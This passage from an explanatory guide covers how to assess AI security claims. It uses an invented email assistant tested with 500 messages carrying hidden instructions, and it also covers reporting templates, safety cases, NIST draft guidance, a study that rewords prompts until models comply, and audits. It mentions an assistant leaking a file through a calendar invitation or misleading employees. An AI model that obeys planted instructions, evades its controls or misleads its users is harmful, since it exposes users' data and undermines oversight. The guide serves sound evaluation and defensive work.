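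- **Autonomy tier:** the assistant proposes actions, and an employee approves each one.
- **Operational design domain:** it handles ordinary business mail for the company's own staff in one country.
- **Action classes:** it may read, summarise and draft, but it may not send mail, make payments or change permissions.
- **Control envelope:** the mail filter is on, the mail server rejects anything the assistant tries to send, and a log records every action.

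Each boundary implies a test that the agent can fail. For example, if the approval records show that employees accept every proposal within seconds, Hsu and colleagues would put the agent in a more autonomous tier, regardless of its settings. They suggest occasionally inserting wrong but harmless proposals to see whether employees catch them, and blocking those proposals from taking effect.

A Profile is valid for a stated period or until a material change, whichever comes first. It lists the changes that would void it, such as a new model, a more consequential type of action or the removal of a critical safeguard. The claim also lapses if the agent operates outside any of its boundaries.

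This works only if the company notices the change. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many AI applications rely on a model that another firm maintains and may update without notice. One possible remedy, which Hsu and colleagues mention in a footnote, is for a Profile to lapse after a set number of days unless somebody reconfirms it with new information.

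The format also limits what a firm may claim at each level of evidence. At Level 1, the firm only compiles its documents and settings, and may say only "This is what we believe we have deployed". At Level 2, it tests the agent in its own environment and may report that it found no critical control failure under the tested conditions. At Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs the tests. A Profile's overall level is the lowest among its four boundaries, so thorough tests of the permissions can't compensate for an untested claim about human approval.

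Even a Level 3 Profile wouldn't support the marketing department's sentence. Hsu and colleagues say that a Profile records operational reliability, not whether a system has adequate cybersecurity or complies with the law, although the Profile's evidence may inform those judgements.

### What the company can write

Completing the six steps leaves the company with these statements. The version number, date and trial are invented.

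| Kind | Supported statement | What would defeat it | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | "In January 2027, we gave version 4.1 of the assistant 500 messages with hidden instructions, once each and with its mail filter on. An automated judge counted 5 successful attacks." | A recount with a different result, or evidence that the harness or log was faulty | Never, because it describes past runs |
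| Inference | "If our team wrote more messages in the same way, we estimate that the judge would count between 0.3% and 2.3% of them as successful (95% interval)." | A fresh batch with a clearly different rate | When the model, filter, tools or settings change |
| Prediction | None available. "We have no supported forecast of successful attacks in customers' mailboxes." | Does not apply | When the company has measured hostile mail and run a trial |
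| Normative statement | "Our security director accepts version 4.1 for a one-month internal trial in which it can propose actions but not take them. We have not judged it ready for regulated use." | A way around the block on actions, or a serious harm that the director didn't consider | At the end of the trial, or when the permissions change |

If the 500 messages came from 50 templates, the company should replace the interval with one that accounts for the clustering. The normative statement also depends on whether someone has tested the block on actions, and whether the director has considered how the assistant could mislead employees without taking any action itself.

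If the team resends one of the five successful messages and the assistant follows it again, the company can also write "version 4.1 is vulnerable to hidden instructions".

### A template for the numbers

Kaur's reporting template has 22 fields for a red-team test that found no harm. An evaluator completes it separately for each model and each kind of harm. The email test did find harm, but most of the fields still apply to it. This table shows the main ones:

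| Field | Entry for the email test | Reason for the field |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and threat model | Unrequested actions, caused by an outsider who knows nothing about the defences | The success rate depends on both |
| Trial unit | One message | A team can't count each message in an adaptive campaign as a separate trial |
| Sample size and number of harmful results | 500 and 5 | Readers can calculate their own interval |
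| Responses per prompt | 1 | More attempts give an attack more chances to succeed |
| Correlation within clusters, and a limit that allows for it | Not measured | Versions of one template provide less evidence than unrelated messages |
| Exact upper limit | 2.32% | It shows how high the rate could plausibly be |
| Smallest difference the test should detect | Not chosen | Choosing it in advance prevents the team from picking a flattering one later |
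| Evidence threshold, with the costs and prior odds behind it | Not set | Readers can substitute their own values |
| Success rate against a system known to be unsafe | Not measured | A failed attack means little if the attackers always fail |
| Success rate of unfamiliar kinds of attack | Not measured | The assistant may have learned to resist only familiar ones |
| Strongest claim the design supports | Does not apply, because Kaur's ladder covers only clean results | The wording of a clean result has to match the size of the test |

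The blank entries show a reader what the company hasn't established. Kaur says that filling in the template mostly means reporting data that laboratories already have. That is true of the counts, but a laboratory that hasn't measured the attackers' success against a known unsafe system would have to run extra experiments.

The template also uses $m$ both for the number of responses per prompt and in the formula for the effective sample size, which could mislead a team that follows it literally. The email team gave each message once, so its $m$ would be 1 and the formula would return an effective sample size of 500, even if the messages came from 50 email templates. To account for the email templates, the team has to enter the number of messages per email template in the formula instead.

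In the template's last field, the evaluator records whether the harm may be too rare for any feasible number of clean results to provide the required evidence. If it may be, Kaur wants the evaluator to name the other evidence that supports the claim.

### Combining several kinds of evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Engineers have long used safety cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. Lee and colleagues describe a common three-part structure. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence establishes a fact, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

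For the email assistant, the main claim might be that the risk of a private file reaching an outsider is acceptably low during the company's first year of use. The company could divide this into smaller claims and support each with different evidence:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The mail server blocks attachments to outside addresses | The server's settings and a test of the rule | An administrator adds an exception |
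| The assistant has no other way to send a file | A review of its tools and attacks by skilled testers | It pastes the contents into a calendar invitation |
| Employees will quickly stop a hijacked assistant | An unannounced exercise | The alarm goes off at night |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | A forecast of leaks and a limit set by a named manager | Clients weren't consulted and reject the limit |

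The first two rows explain why attacks would fail, so they can support a broader claim than the count of 5 in 500 can. The last row is a normative claim, so it needs a limit as well as technical evidence.

Lee and colleagues argue that a safety case for AI needs more frequent revision than one for traditional machinery because developers discover many of a model's abilities after training it. They also note that AI developers often have to argue by comparison, for example that a system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. This can be reasonable, but often nobody certified the old arrangement as safe. If staff expose many files, showing that an assistant exposes no more than they do is little evidence that it is safe.

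There is also no agreed way to combine the evidence. Kaur suggests that if we knew the limit on how far each source could change the odds, we could call a safety case unsound when it claimed more confidence than its sources could jointly provide. But she has no method for combining the limits, and isn't sure the idea would work for real cases that mix numbers with qualitative arguments. A reader can at least check whether several pieces of evidence depend on the same assumption. If three of them assume that mail is the only way out of the company's systems, a forgotten file-sharing tool would undermine all three.

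### What official guidance covers

AI 800-2 is draft guidance on automated benchmarks from NIST, the US standards institute. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as an initial public draft, released on 30 January 2026, with comments due by 31 March. No final version seems to have followed, so anyone who cites it should check whether it is still a draft and, if so, call it one.

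The draft has three parts: defining the objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. DCOD's French-language summary, *Agents IA* (2026), says the draft provides a framework for reporting "qualified" results and stresses external validity, which is whether test performance matches behaviour in real use. According to DCOD, evaluators following the draft should also document settings such as the model's reasoning effort and fix a budget for each test, for example 500,000 weighted tokens. A qualified claim would therefore read "the agent completed 40% of the tasks within this budget and with these settings" rather than "the agent can complete 40% of such tasks".

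The draft offers limited help with security claims. According to its introduction, as quoted in a comment from Princeton University, it focuses on measuring what models can do, although many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness. NIST says that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective and plans voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

A more recent document, NAAIMES (2026), excludes both the interpretation of results and red-team testing. Evaluators who want to know what they can conclude from an attack success rate therefore have to rely mostly on research papers, many of them recent preprints.

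### What researchers found in published claims

Kaur made a preliminary review of nine reports by AI developers on their models. Only one result included exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. This was probably Claude 2's result of 4 harmful outcomes in 328 prompts, which she discusses in detail. No report described how far the trials depended on one another. The newest report dates from May 2025, so the review may not reflect current practice. Kaur plans to publish a fuller audit separately.

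Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) asked in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* whether outsiders can test what developers say about their models. They examined sections on self-harm, violence and bias in the system cards (the reports published with a model) of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Software extracted 178 possible claims, and three researchers judged that 56 of them were claims about the model. Their rules excluded, for example, statements about future plans and descriptions of test methods.

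Outsiders could test 29 of the 56 claims by sending prompts to the model. Of the other 27, 18 concerned internal behaviour or a test process that outsiders couldn't repeat, 6 concerned one component in isolation, and 3 couldn't be objectively confirmed or contradicted by any prompt. Claims that outsiders can't test can still be true, but readers without inside access have to trust the developer.

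SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark of unsafe requests, had at least one prompt relevant to 17 of the 29 testable claims. Compliance with a harmful request would count against 9 of those claims, but it would confirm the claim that models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts".

Both models refused more than 95% of the original 97 prompts. The researchers then produced 1,836 reworded versions and looked for cases where a model refused the original but complied with a reworded version. Three automated judges flagged 312 such cases by majority vote. People reviewed all 312 and confirmed only 19, or 6.1%. Those 19 contradicted 6 of the 9 claims.

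Many of the false alarms came from faulty prompts rather than mistaken judges. In a sample of 150 reworded prompts, 89% kept the original harmful request, compared with only 28% that clearly did among the 312 flagged cases. A model is more likely to comply with a prompt that has accidentally become harmless, so faulty prompts are overrepresented among the apparent failures. The same could happen in the email test, which is another reason to read the five successful cases even if the messages are sound overall.

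A single counterexample is enough to contradict a claim that allows no exceptions, so the 6 contradicted claims don't show that the models usually misbehave. A confirmed failure occurred for only 11 of the 167 combinations of model and original prompt that the researchers could examine.

Some of the contradictions also depend on how one reads the claim. Anthropic wrote in its card that Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to answer questions in a bias test, and that this did "not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". Moshood and colleagues counted a response listing slurs against Asian Americans as a counterexample. Anthropic could reply that its sentence was only about declining to answer in that test. The three researchers agreed only moderately about which claims a compliant response could contradict. Anthropic would have settled the matter by stating more clearly what its sentence covered.

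The study covers three safety topics and two models, and it doesn't test security claims. The reviewers looked only at cases the automated judges had flagged, so they may have missed others. They reported the remaining 3 of the 9 claims as "no counterexample observed" instead of calling them verified, which is good wording for any test that looks for failures and finds none.

### Questions to ask about someone else's claim

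A reader of a security report can follow the six steps in reverse, starting from the published claim and looking for the evidence that should support it. Some warning signs are visible without access to the system.

| Warning sign | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| A percentage without counts | How many attacks succeeded, and how many runs did the team start? |
| "Secure" or "robust" without a named attacker | Against whom, with what access and how many attempts? |
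| A success rate of 0% | Did every attack arrive, and could the same testers break a system known to be weak? |
| Thousands of test prompts | How many templates or separate campaigns produced them? |
| Verdicts from an automated judge alone | Who read the flagged cases, and who checked a sample of the rest? |
| A lower rate than a competitor's | Did both systems face the same number of attempts, and how often did the judge err on each? |
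| A test of a model cited as evidence about a product | Which filters, tools and permissions were on? |
| "Will", "in production" or "real-world" | How often do real attacks occur, and who measured that? |
| "Safe enough" or "acceptable risk" | Who set the limit, when, and who would suffer the harm? |
| "Compliant" or "certified" | With which provision, for which version, and on whose authority? |
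| No test date or version number | What has changed since the test? |
| Only favourable results | Which other tests did the company run? |

A company may have good reasons for not answering. For example, publishing the full text of a successful attack could help criminals. In that case, the reader should mark the claim as unresolved instead of assuming it is false, and could also ask the company to let someone else see the evidence.

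### What an outside auditor can add

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Auditors would check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue that published information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether its conclusions generalise, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

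An auditor can answer these questions only with access to confidential material. Brundage and colleagues list the inner workings of models, training processes, records of computing resources, governance records and interviews with staff, with the amount of access depending on the audit. For the email assistant, an auditor might need the following:

| What the auditor could find out | Access needed |
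|---|---|
| Whether the judge's 5 successes were real | The transcripts and the definition of success |
| Whether the company left out worse results | Records of every test and interviews with the testers |
| Whether customers have the version that the team tested | Deployment records and current settings |
| Whether a different team could break the assistant | Permission to attack it with methods of the auditor's choice |
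| Whether managers acted on the findings | Meeting records and interviews with managers |

Much of this can stay confidential. Part of the audit team could examine sensitive records at the company's offices under a non-disclosure agreement. The auditor could publish a summary and give the full report to the board and, in some cases, a regulator. The company should be able to correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

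Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels, which describe how much the auditor takes on trust. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it for all developers of advanced models. They want the leading developers to reach the second soon. At that level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine more of the organisation. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the methods for the third and fourth levels don't exist yet. A writer who describes a company only as "independently audited" therefore leaves out how much the auditor could check.

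They also want audit findings to list the assumptions they depend on and to expire automatically when an important one stops being true, because an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest combining periodic audits of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, with reviews after major releases or incidents and automated monitoring of settings that change often.

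Independence is hard to guarantee when the company pays the auditor. The payment-card scanners that certified a deliberately vulnerable shop were outside assessors too. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, that people wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry, and that another body oversee the auditors. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could benefit from more demand for audits. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but readers should ask the auditors for evidence too, including how often they have found faults that the companies had missed.
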